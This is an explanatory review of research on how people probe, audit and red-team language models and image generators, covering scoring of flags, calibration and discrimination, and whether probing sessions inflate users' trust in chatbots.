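# Probing language models to judge their behaviour: what guided exercises teach people and what they measure

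## What people do when they probe a language model, and what can be scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Probing means questioning a language model to learn how it behaves, rather than to get a task done. Universities, technology companies and government bodies have organised probing exercises, some giving participants only a chat window and others adding worked examples, report forms or purpose-built tools. Participants usually produce complaints about particular replies and an opinion about how much the model deserves to be trusted. Judging the value of either requires some idea of what a person can learn from a handful of replies.

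The same model can reply differently to the same person. One reason is chance, because a language model builds a reply piece by piece and, in ordinary use, picks each piece partly at random from the likely continuations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, allow for this by noting that a model may return a probability distribution over replies instead of one fixed reply. Wording also affects replies. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday cause and effect, and minor changes to the prompt (the text that poses the question) often led both people and models to make errors. Replies also depend on context, meaning everything already in the conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), each participant had five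 conversations with an assistant that could draw on all the earlier ones, so a reply in the fifth might depend on something the participant wrote in the first.

One reply is therefore a small sample of a model's behaviour. If a model gives a bad reply to some question one time in ten, a person who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Asking three times, each in a fresh conversation, still leaves a 73% chance, and it takes 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad reply at least once.

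### One session, step by step

Nadia, an invented participant, has half an hour with a chatbot and instructions to look for unfair answers. She starts with the suspicion that it may advise women to ask for less money than men.

She then has to turn the suspicion into a question. She wants an example of the chatbot's behaviour, and asking it outright whether it treats women unfairly would get her a statement about the chatbot instead. So she writes as Emma, a laboratory technician with a job offer of £34,000, and asks what salary to request. The reply suggests £36,000.

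Nadia can't tell from this reply alone whether there is a problem, since £36,000 may be sensible advice. She sends the same message under the name Jack in a new conversation and gets a suggestion of £38,000. She is tempted to flag the output, meaning to report it as wrong, unfair or otherwise a problem, but first she sends the Emma message again and gets £37,500. The two replies to Emma differ by £1,500, not much less than the £2,000 between the first Emma reply and the Jack reply. She would need many replies under each name to separate bias from chance, and she has twelve minutes left. She might flag the pair anyway, or try something else instead.

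At the end she fills in a questionnaire about how trustworthy she finds the chatbot. She bases her answer on the whole half hour, including the chatbot's quick, polite manner and replies that had nothing to do with salaries. By now she also has a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, which she will use to predict what it does next. People extend such ideas from one case to another. Vafa and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a model answer university physics questions and may then expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its grasp of Japanese literature. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier experiments in which people formed their mental models early and went on making poor decisions with them after the system had changed.

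Real participants work in much the same way. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people search an image generator for harmful biases in *WeAudit*. One participant looked at the pictures for "An African man and his car", guessed that the system might tie certain objects to certain people, and tried the prompt again with "in the U.S." and then "in Africa" added. Nadia did the same thing, though with a language model rather than an image generator. Another participant had trouble at the step where Nadia hesitated. This person compared "Rich People" with "Poor People", noticed that all the poor people wore the same style of dress, and could not say why this bothered them.

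### Four formats

Studies differ in how much participants direct the probing session. In free probing, people choose their own questions with little or no advice on method. For example, in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people could talk to a chatbot about anything and flag whatever they found wrong.

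Guided probing adds support, and most tools built for it serve user audits, in which ordinary users search a system for harmful or biased behaviour. The tool that Deng and colleagues built shows the results of two prompts side by side, keeps a history of past prompts, and offers examples from a set of 50 taken from earlier expert audits. On its report form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Other people can then discuss and check the report. Forty-five users worked with the tool over three weeks. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, adapted the same sequence of steps to a shopping chatbot and gave some of the work to AI agents. One agent suggests questions, another points out possible failures, and a third drafts the report, while the human auditor decides what counts as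 a failure and what to submit. Each of the 71 auditors worked both with and without the agents, so the researchers could compare the two conditions for the same people.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. At one public red-teaming event, held at the DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies. An attacker looks for any failure, however unusual the question that produces it, whereas Nadia wants a fair picture of how the chatbot treats people who ask for advice.

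In prediction tasks, people say in advance what a model will do. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, a respondent reads a question and estimates how likely a language model is to answer it correctly. The respondent then sees how a model answered a different question, and revises the estimate. The change in the estimate shows what the person took from that one reply. Most randomly drawn pairs of questions produced no change, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds. They ended with 18,972 responses on questions from 79 kinds of task. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), participants wrote the standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

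Prediction tasks are the easiest of the four to score because every participant commits to an answer that someone can check. The survey version ensures this by not letting participants choose the questions, so a person could do well without knowing what to ask a chatbot.

### Six outcomes and the standards they need

To score a judgement, researchers need a ground truth, which is an independent standard to compare it with. Only some of the outcomes that studies report require one.

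| Outcome | What researchers record | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | How many flags people raise, and of what kind | None for a count |
| Accuracy of flags | How many flags point to real problems, and how many real problems people miss | A verdict on every output the person saw, flagged or not |
| Accuracy of predictions | What people expect the model to do | What the model does, plus an answer key if the prediction is about correctness |
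| Perceived trustworthiness | Questionnaire ratings | None |
| Confidence | A stated probability that an answer is right | None to record it, an answer key to score it |
| Reliance | Whether people act on the model's output | None for the rate, the correct answer to judge whether relying was wise |

Flags are harder to score than factual errors such as a wrong date, because whether a reply demeans someone may depend on who reads it. Deng and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners, who said that their teams have no ground truth for audit reports and must rely on other auditors to verify them. They added that a report nobody else agrees with may still be important, especially if it comes from a member of a marginalised group. In the audit tool's verification survey, other people therefore say whether a report is clear and whether they can understand why its writer saw harm. Their answers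 provide a useful measure of agreement, but people who agree may still be wrong.

Researchers can get a firmer standard for scoring by arranging the model's errors themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, researchers instructed the model to argue for set positions, some of them incorrect, so they knew in advance when a participant ought to disbelieve it. However, the mistakes a model makes under such instructions may not resemble the ones it makes by itself. The other common solution is to use test questions with an answer key. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took 350 multiple-choice questions from a standard test set, showed participants the model's explanation of its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. This gives a clean score for confidence,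 but only on questions that have an answer key, which Nadia's lacks.

Sometimes the scoring standard is itself questionable. Karny and colleagues scored participants against numbers they computed from the model's internal activity as it processed the chatbot's instructions, not against the chatbot's conversations. A participant who correctly predicted how the chatbot would talk could still get a low score if the internal measure was inaccurate.

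Perceived trustworthiness is how far a person believes a model deserves trust. It is easy to collect because it requires no ground truth, but that also makes it hard to interpret. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people use the word "trust" for both the trust that users feel and the trustworthiness that a system has earned, and that fluent or friendly language can increase users' trust without making the system more trustworthy. If Nadia's rating rises from four to five on a seven-point scale, the change is an improvement only if the chatbot deserved the five. *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, a literature review by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, also found a shortage of validated questionnaires, meaning ones tested to see whether they measure what they are meant to. Researchers tend to adapt old questions or write their own, so a one-point rise in one study may not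 equal a one-point rise in another.

Reliance means acting on a model's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Zhou and colleagues prefer to measure reliance because observers can see it, whereas trust is a state of mind. In their trivia game, a player either relies on the agent's answer or chooses to look up the answer later. Relying on a right answer earns points, relying on a wrong one loses points, and choosing to look it up scores zero.

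Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 participants answer each question alone, then see the model's advice, then answer again. Reliance shows most clearly when the first answer and the advice conflict. Someone who switches to wrong advice over-relies, someone who rejects right advice under-relies, and appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and oneself when it is not. Scoring reliance can take care even when the correct answer is known. In one task, participants guessed the number of beans in a jar, and a suggestion that was far too low could still help someone whose first guess was even lower, so the value of the advice depended on that first guess.

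### Calibration and discrimination

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a model and the model's actual reliability. When people express their trust as probabilities, they are well calibrated if 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance of being right are right, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the ability to tell the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) insist on distinguishing the two, because good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. They discuss the confidence that models attach to their own answers, but the same reasoning applies to people.

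If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a person gives each answer an 80% chance of being right, the person is perfectly calibrated. But they can't use these estimates to pick out the errors, because the right and wrong answers all got the same figure. They can accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, or check them all, and their estimates give them no reason to start with any particular one.

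A second person gives 95% to 80 of the answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the remaining 20, of which 4 are right. This person is just as well calibrated (76 is 95% of 80, and 4 is 20% of 20), but their estimates are far more useful to them, because checking only the 20 answers they doubt catches 16 of the 20 errors. A person can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Someone who gives 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one separates the two perfectly but badly underrates the model.

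A common score for discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first person scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second scores about 0.88. Perfect separation scores 1. When the confidence comes from the model itself, Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

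Steyvers and colleagues used both ideas to compare people with models. Their calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's internal confidence does. Their discrimination gap is the difference between how well those two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. A single questionnaire rating can't measure discrimination. If Nadia's session ends with one number for the chatbot as a whole, then even if that number is perfectly fair, she won't know which replies to check, just like the first person.

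Some people who study probing hold that guidance helps participants find problems they would otherwise miss. Others warn that probing can lead people to trust a model more than they should, and still others that conversation alone, however skilful, does not show how a model will behave. These views are compatible. Assessing them depends largely on what a count of reported problems measures, whether probing skills can be taught, and whether the resulting judgements match the model's real performance, all of which remain in dispute.

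## The view that guided probing helps people find problems

The case for guided probing begins with the fact that experts test only what occurs to them. People who red-team language models also tend to share a background. None of the 22 participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported red-teaming with anyone from outside computer science. One researcher among them struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

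Users together know far more settings than any such team. A teacher knows what pupils actually ask, and a member of a minority may recognise an insult that outsiders take for a compliment. But developers don't learn these things automatically. One participant in the study by Deng and colleagues was troubled by how the image generator dressed poor people but could not say why, so they had noticed something real but had nothing to report yet. User-audit researchers claim that the right support solves this problem by suggesting where to look, making comparison easy, and drawing out an explanation that a stranger can check.

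When researchers say that guidance "helped", they may mean that people found more problems, described them in more detail, wrote reports that practitioners could use, or were right more often. A tool can achieve any one of these without the others.

### Two early tools

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that lets people with no technical training audit Perspective API, a program that publishers use to score online comments for toxicity. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes how an audit works. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate a much larger collection, so they don't have to label thousands of comments by hand. The user then picks a topic, sees where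 Perspective's scores differ from their predicted ratings, selects examples and writes down what is wrong with them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The 17 participants found problems that expert audits had already documented, and some that those audits had rarely reported. For example, they found that Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and penalised slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The study compared these findings with the experts' published ones and had no group working without the tool. The result therefore supports the claim that lay people with good support can add to an expert list, but it doesn't show how much the support contributed.

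Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, applied a similar idea to language models. They first watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms look for errors in a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. The experts drew on what they knew about such programs and turned single errors into hypotheses. One saw the program label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would mislabel any sentence that starts happily and ends badly. The resulting tool, AdaTest++, builds these habits into fill-in-the-blank requests that less experienced auditors can send to a language model, which then writes test questions for them.

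Six employees of a technology company then tried it, three of them on a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In half an hour, each of those three saved about 20 failures on average, 21 passes and 6 cases marked "Not sure". The tool keeps the unsure cases in a separate folder because people refine their idea of a failure as they work. The other three employees audited a sentiment program, and the rate across both groups was 0.83 failures a minute. Rastogi and colleagues had no group that worked without the tool. They compare their rate with published rates of 0.2 to 0.5 for one earlier tool and 0.6 to 2 for another, whose users had simpler tasks.

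The auditors also decided for themselves what counted as a failure. Their instructions defined a failure as an answer that was highly likely to be false. The bot's claim that there is no scientific proof that the Earth is round clearly fits that definition. But the auditors also counted its opinion that the best band is probably Radiohead as a failure, while they put its answer that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing holiday in the "Not sure" folder. The rate of 0.83 a minute therefore measures how quickly people found outputs they objected to, by standards that varied from answer to answer.

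### From a suspicion to a usable report

A developer can do little with the message "your chatbot is sexist". Deng and colleagues designed WeAudit with both users and industry practitioners so that practitioners could use what users found. The following example takes Nadia, the invented participant who suspected that a chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries, through the steps of an imagined version for language models.

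She would first compare the replies to Emma and Jack, which the tool would show side by side so that she no longer had to remember one while reading the other. Next she would consider what differed, whether the difference could hurt anyone, and whom. Then she would see other people's findings. If an earlier auditor had reported that an image generator drew engineers as men, she might think of varying Emma's occupation as well as her name. She would then fill in the report form, and other users would check what she had written. One of them might send the same messages again and find no difference.

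Each step addresses a different way an audit can fail. Side-by-side comparison is for people who see nothing wrong in a single output, and other people's examples are for those who have run out of ideas. The form makes people who feel vaguely uneasy say what is bothering them. Verification reveals when an odd reply was a one-off, provided that the verifiers repeat the test and don't just read the report.

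Deng and colleagues had 45 users work with WeAudit over three weeks and interviewed 10 practitioners who work on generative AI. They concluded that WeAudit helped users notice and think about possible harms, and express them in ways that practitioners could act on. By "helped" they meant that the findings were richer and more usable, but the study had no comparison group. The evidence for usability is what practitioners said in interviews, which doesn't show that the reports led to any fixes. The practitioners also couldn't settle whether the reports were correct, because they said they had no ground truth for them.

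### A comparison with and without guidance

In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 20 students and 4 expert auditors. The audited system was again an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Their tool, Vipera, gives two kinds of guidance. One is a diagram that divides the pictures into parts, such as the background, a doctor and the doctor's gender, and charts how often each feature occurs. The other is AI-written suggestions for new prompts and criteria. A criterion is a feature to check in every picture, such as whether the doctor wears a stethoscope. A language model checks the pictures and labels them.

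Everyone started with a basic version of the tool, without the diagram or the suggestions. Half the participants then used a version with only the diagram, and the other half used one with only the suggestions. Everyone finished with the full tool. They had 15 minutes with each version to gather as many insights as they could.

People checked more criteria with either kind of guidance, and the most with the full tool. The suggestions also led them to try more prompts and generate more pictures. Participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool than with the basic one, and those who received the suggestions alone found the work much less mentally demanding than before. But participants saved fewer charts and pictures as evidence. Huang and colleagues used these bookmarks as a rough count of insights, and the number per prompt fell from 1.2 with the basic version to 0.8 with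 the full one.

Huang and colleagues think the suggestions drew people towards exploring and away from documenting. Another possible explanation is that the full tool always came last, when participants had already spent half an hour on the same image generator and had probably made the easy discoveries. The fixed order also weakens the positive results, since people may try more prompts in a third session because they know the software by then. AI wrote 78% of the criteria that people used in the full tool, so part of the increase in criteria comes from people accepting suggestions.

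The experiment gives better evidence that guidance widened people's search than that it improved their findings. Huang and colleagues also judged the reports more varied with guidance. One participant, for example, noticed after an AI suggestion that every picture showed its subject from the front. They did not score the reports for accuracy. Every version of the tool, even the basic one, included a labelling model. Many participants noticed that it mislabelled pictures, but only about half tried to correct it, and many ended up trusting the wrong labels. One of the experts preferred just to look at the pictures. He thought that if he had started with a version that made suggestions, he would probably have relied on them and missed what he saw by looking.

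### Seventeen teenagers try to break AI

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, held a two-hour workshop for 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17, most of whom had some computing experience. The teenagers used an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search bar suggestions. They were asked to "break" each one by getting it to produce something that they thought was incorrect, that they disagreed with, or that could harm people. On a paper log, they wrote what they typed, what they observed, and whether they had broken the AI (yes, no or unsure).

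Some participants had knowledge that few professional testers would have. One girl who crochets asked for pictures of crocheted clothes and saw that they had no recognisable stitches, which matters to people who work out a pattern by looking closely at a garment. Another knew a lot about sharks and noticed that the image generator had drawn the wrong species. Several tried slang and social media jokes, which they thought AI would be slow to keep up with.

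After the first round, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias. They showed pictures generated for "a wedding", search results for "secretary" that were mostly white women, and the search bar's suggestions for completing "why are asian". The group discussed how biased AI can harm people and whether all biased AI is bad. The group then tried to break the same three systems again, for about half as long as in the first round.

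| Share of the total in each round | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Inputs that checked a fact | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Problems identified as harmful bias | 34.5% | 69.7% |
| Problems identified as misinformation | 40.0% | 22.7% |

The study had no control group, so it is unclear what a second round would have looked like without the lesson. But identity-related inputs rose in both groups of teenagers, from 0% to 36% in one and from 23% to 68% in the other. The most likely cause is the lesson, which directed the teenagers' attention to identity. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that identity bias is not necessarily more important to audit than other harms, and that this kind of support may narrow people's focus. Two rounds in one afternoon also can't show whether people can learn to recognise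 a failure pattern and keep using that knowledge.

The teenagers then used an auditing tool that set two generated images side by side and included a form for reporting how harmful the output was, why, to whom, and how to improve it. One participant compared "Soccer player" with "Ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second, though neither prompt mentioned gender. Two participants tried prompts about social bias after trying none in the two earlier rounds. Solyst and colleagues found the reasoning in these reports fuller than in the logs. The first activity had been sociable, with a lot of laughing, but participants used the tool mostly alone and often reported disgust.

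This workshop comes closer than the others to checking whether people were right. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries marked "yes", saw harm in 19 of the 20 reports made with the tool, and found the reasoning compelling in 18. These figures are high, but an output counted as broken if a teenager disagreed with it, and people are rarely wrong about whether they disagree with something. The researchers who judged the entries had also taught the lesson. They give a single figure for all the "yes" entries, which doesn't show whether accuracy improved after the lesson or how many problems the teenagers overlooked.

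Letting users design the guidance might reduce the narrowing. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), 22 participants in workshops for educators in Hawai'i sketched auditing tools they would find useful. One of the two host schools has a Hawaiian-language immersion programme, and its teachers would probably want to check things that no outside designer would have put on a form. The participants only produced designs, so whether such tools find more problems has yet to be tested.

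### From pictures to conversations

WeAudit and Vipera were tested on image generators, and none of the three systems the teenagers examined was a chatbot. But the basic method carries over to language models without much trouble. Changing one detail of a prompt, comparing the results and asking for a written explanation of the harm all work for a question about salary as well as for a picture of a doctor.

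Looking at many outputs at once is harder with text than with pictures. Anyone can see in seconds that 15 pictures of doctors all show men, but 15 replies about salaries take minutes to read. The difference may be a warmer tone or an option that the chatbot mentioned to Jack but not to Emma. A language model could label the replies, as one labelled the pictures in Vipera, but users would again have to notice when the labels were wrong.

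Unlike pictures, conversations develop over several turns. Two conversations soon diverge because each new message answers a different reply, so a side-by-side display no longer isolates one change. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups targeted by stereotypes tried to draw harmful replies from language models in sessions of about 45 minutes. Their attempts took 6.7 turns on average, and the longest took 26. The study classed 52 of the 82 attempts as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. People affected by stereotypes can evidently bring out harmful text, but totals for the whole group don't show whether other people would have succeeded less often. Participants also found the work hard, rating effort highest among the six workload questions.

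Park and colleagues had people audit a text chatbot both with and without AI agents. This comparison isolates what the agents add. To measure what guidance as a whole adds to free probing, a study would need a group with only a chat window, and someone to judge every reply that either group saw.

### More findings, but are they correct?

The main objection to this view is that nobody has shown the extra findings to be more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, of which 20 have a real problem. An unguided person flags 10 replies, and 8 of those flags are right. A guided person flags 30. If 15 of the 30 are right, guidance has nearly doubled the number of real problems found, but it has also raised the number of false alarms from 2 to 15. If only 8 are right, the guided person has found no more real problems and has raised 20 more false alarms. A study that reports only the number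 of flags would show the same threefold improvement in both cases.

The worry is greater when the guidance suggests what to find. Someone who has just seen a lesson on gender bias, or accepted a suggestion to check for it, may read bias into an ordinary difference between two replies. None of the five studies rules this out. In the AdaTest++ audits, the users themselves decided what had failed, and the Vipera study counted bookmarks as a measure of insights.

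A defender can argue that finding problems is only the first stage. A false alarm takes a developer time to check, while a problem that nobody reports goes on affecting people. By this reasoning, 15 real problems among 30 flags are worth having, provided that someone checks the flags. This is a good argument for a company with staff to sort the reports. It helps Nadia much less, because she has to decide by herself whether to take the chatbot's advice. With half her flags wrong, she would think worse of the chatbot than it deserves.

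### Harms that outsiders misjudge

User-audit researchers also question the standard of accuracy. They argue that the people affected by some harms are the best judges of them, so a flag that outsiders reject may still be right. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some participants flagged a language model's replies as stereotyped or offensive while others found the same replies neutral or appropriate, and these perceptions varied with gender identity. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about social media comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. People from historically harassed groups, and people who had been harassed themselves, were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

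These differences could mean that affected people detect harm that others miss, or that they overestimate it. Surveys can't show which. But if a panel of people who have never been harassed sets the ground truth, every extra flag will count as a mistake, and the most knowledgeable participants will get the lowest accuracy scores. IndieLabel avoids this by measuring the system against the user's own ratings.

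The modest version of the argument from lived experience is that experience makes people better at detecting problems. They recognise a coded insult, and once they explain it others can usually see it too, which is a reason to ask people to explain what they flag. The strong version is that their reaction is part of the harm. If a reply regularly humiliates the people it describes, it has hurt them, whatever anyone else thinks of the wording, so a panel of outsiders can't overrule their verdict.

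The strong version of this view is harder to defend when affected people disagree. Some IndieLabel users objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer aimed it at someone, while others objected to any use of it in their community. A developer still has to choose between these positions, and settling disputed flags is a separate problem.

Neither version covers every kind of problem. The girl who knew about sharks was right because the picture showed the wrong species, and a marine biologist could have confirmed it. Nadia's suspicion that the chatbot suggests lower salaries to women is also a factual matter, which depends on averages over many replies. Her experience of being underpaid may give her good reason to ask the question, but she can't learn the average from it. But if the chatbot had advised Emma to be grateful for the offer and not to seem pushy,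 Nadia might be a better judge than its developers of whether that was demeaning.

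## The view that probing can raise trust the model has not earned

Some researchers worry that probing a model can lead people to trust it more than its behaviour justifies. A person might look for problems, find few, have a pleasant and useful conversation along the way, and come away with a better opinion of the model. That opinion may matter more than the problems they flagged, because they will still hold it the next time they ask a chatbot for advice.

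### Trust rose even when people found problems

The main evidence is the free-probing study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, who asked 254 participants from the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants had 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use of chatbots. The announcement of the project by TRAILS, the research institute that funded it, included the example of looking for sex bias by asking about women's pay, which is almost exactly what Nadia does. In the study itself, participants chose their own topics. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, they often looked for obvious problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts.

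Participants frequently failed to find the problems they expected, and those who started with more trust were less likely to flag anything. Overall, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after the session than before it, whether or not they had detected a problem. Trust could rise quickly even among people who began as sceptics. The rise may still be small, though, and a tenth of a point on a five-point scale probably wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

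The university's account describes people who treated a session of trick questions as their own audit of the chatbot, and assumed it was reliable if it made no mistakes. That would explain why trust rose in people who found no faults, but not why it also rose in people who did find one. Either something else about the session impressed them, or they had expected the chatbot to do worse.

### Two proposed causes

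Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people treat a chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned, when each is only one of many the model might have produced. If Nadia asks a careers adviser whether women should request lower salaries and he says no, she has learned something about his views, and he will probably say the same tomorrow. If she reads a chatbot's reply the same way, she will see no reason to ask again after one good answer.

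They also think that people rely on surface cues, which are easily noticed features that don't in themselves show that a reply is right or fair. They single out the chatbot's performance and usefulness. The university's account adds a professional tone, fast responses and the mere presence of citations. Suppose the chatbot helps Nadia write an excellent email to her future employer. That is good evidence that it can write emails, but if she also rates it as fairer, she is judging its bias by how well it writes.

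The researchers describe these causes only as likely. Their claims differ in how directly the study supports them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness ratings rose after probing | Measured, by comparing ratings before and after |
| They rose whether or not people detected a problem | Measured |
| People with more initial trust flagged less | Measured, but only as an association |
| People often did not find what they expected | Measured against their own expectations |
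| Lay users are poorly equipped to find problems alone | Interpretation: the problems may not have been there to find |
| Seeing replies as deliberate, and relying on surface cues, raised trust | Interpretation |

For example, if the chatbot treated men and women alike in all 551 conversations, the people who looked for sex bias and found none were right.

### How much do surface cues matter?

Other studies give the surface-cue explanation some support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated chatbot answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them. But appearance wasn't the only influence, because they rated answers with random citations lower than answers with accurate ones. People who checked the citations also tended to give lower ratings. Checking may have revealed weaknesses, or people may have been more likely to check answers they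 already doubted.

People can also come to trust a model because it follows instructions. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to produce them, and seven participants took its ability to follow their instructions as evidence that it was trustworthy. But following instructions often led to bad charts. The researchers judged 42 charts unusable or less usable, and ChatGPT did not identify a problem with any of them. Participants tended to react only after something looked wrong.

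Evidence on tone is weaker. In the year before their probing study, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 people in the United States about trust, fairness and risk. To measure trust, they adapted the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a 12-question questionnaire that earlier researchers had validated on systems such as Apple's Siri. With chatbots, the questions about competence did not form a separate group, which left benevolence (whether a chatbot will do its best to help), reliability, and freedom from personal risk. Average scores on all three were near 3, the middle of the scale. Politeness, which the researchers measured as part of fairness, averaged 3.9.

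In the survey, the correlation between how polite people found chatbots and how much they trusted their reliability was only 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other part of fairness, which covers matters such as accuracy, neutrality and honesty, had a correlation of 0.71 with reliability. These figures are evidence against the idea that politeness is a large part of why people think chatbots reliable. They don't rule it out, because the survey had only two questions about politeness, and a crude measure tends to weaken a correlation. The survey also asked about chatbots in general, so it didn't measure how a polite reply affects someone in the middle of a conversation.

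Usefulness is the hardest cue to dismiss as superficial, because accurate replies are usually more useful than inaccurate ones. A person who trusts a helpful chatbot more is therefore partly responding to real evidence of ability. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, the strongest predictors of overall trust were ChatGPT's perceived expertise and perceived compliance with ethical standards, followed by ease of use. The students cared about expertise, though they may have judged it by its appearance. Tolsdorf and colleagues fear a later mistake, in which someone takes competence at one kind of task as proof of reliability or fairness in another.

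### What a session without problems can show

Suppose, as an illustration not drawn from these studies, that a model fails on 2% of prompts and a person tries ten. The chance that all ten replies are sound is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

The same calculation, done in reverse, shows which failure rates a clean session rules out. By the usual 95% standard, ten good replies in a row rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. If *p* is the failure rate, the limit is where (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 26%. So a person who has seen ten good replies can't rule out, at this standard, that the model fails on a quarter of all prompts.

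| Clean prompts in a row | Chance of this if the model fails on 2% of prompts | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | Above about 26% |
| 30 | 55% | Above about 9.5% |
| 50 | 36% | Above about 5.8% |
| 149 | 5% | Above just under 2% |

It takes 149 clean prompts to bring the limit below 2%. Nadia has 30 minutes, and at one prompt a minute she would need about two and a half hours.

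Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent, when each reply in a conversation depends on what came before. The participants in the probing study had about two conversations each. If we count as pessimistically as possible and treat each conversation as a single trial, two conversations without a failure rule out only a model that goes wrong in more than 78% of conversations.

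The calculation also assumes that the prompts represent the uses the person wants to judge. Everyday topics are a reasonable choice for judging everyday use. Nadia would learn almost nothing about the chatbot's salary advice by seeing it refuse to give bomb-making instructions. But if probers deliberately choose prompts that are harder than their usual ones, a clean session is better evidence about normal use than the table indicates.

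Finally, the person must recognise every failure. Someone who notices only half of them will think a model that fails on 2% of prompts fails on 1%. The chance of seeing no problem in ten prompts then rises to 90%, and they need 299 clean prompts instead of 149 to rule out a true failure rate of 2%.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) shows that people do miss failures. Fifteen people used a security chatbot to set up a work laptop, and it gave them sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants had the least trust in advice to leave the laptop unencrypted or disable its screen lock, because it contradicted what they knew. But they generally accepted a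 recommendation to run several antivirus programs at once, because it seemed plausible that one would catch what another missed.

These participants thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was, so people looking for faults might have done better. As the study's title suggests, people may also follow advice they doubt, so the number who complied may overstate the number who noticed nothing. Even so, a prober who received the antivirus advice might mistake it for another good reply and trust the chatbot more.

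Software that checks replies for people can also reassure them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used an extension that flagged risks in chatbots' replies. Trust ratings rose for only five people, four of whom attributed the rise to reassurance from the extension or to the lack of flags. The lack of a flag is a good reason to trust a reply only if the extension catches most failures. Ratings stayed the same for 32 participants, but 19 of them said they had become more cautious or critical. How carefully someone reads can therefore change without a change in their trust rating, so the higher ratings in the probing study don't prove that people became less careful.

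### When more trust is the right response

A session without failures is weak evidence that a model is reliable, but it should still raise a person's trust somewhat. Suppose Nadia thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which fails on 2% of prompts, or a bad one, which fails on 20%. The good chatbot would get through ten prompts without failing 82% of the time, and the bad one 11% of the time. After ten prompts without a failure, she should be about 88% sure that she has the good one, and her estimate of the chance that the next reply fails should drop from 11% to about 4%.

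If Nadia had been choosing between failure rates of 2% and 5%, the same ten prompts would have raised her confidence in the better chatbot only from 50% to 58%. A short session can help a person reject the idea that a model is terrible, but it gives very little evidence about whether a fairly good model is good enough to rely on.

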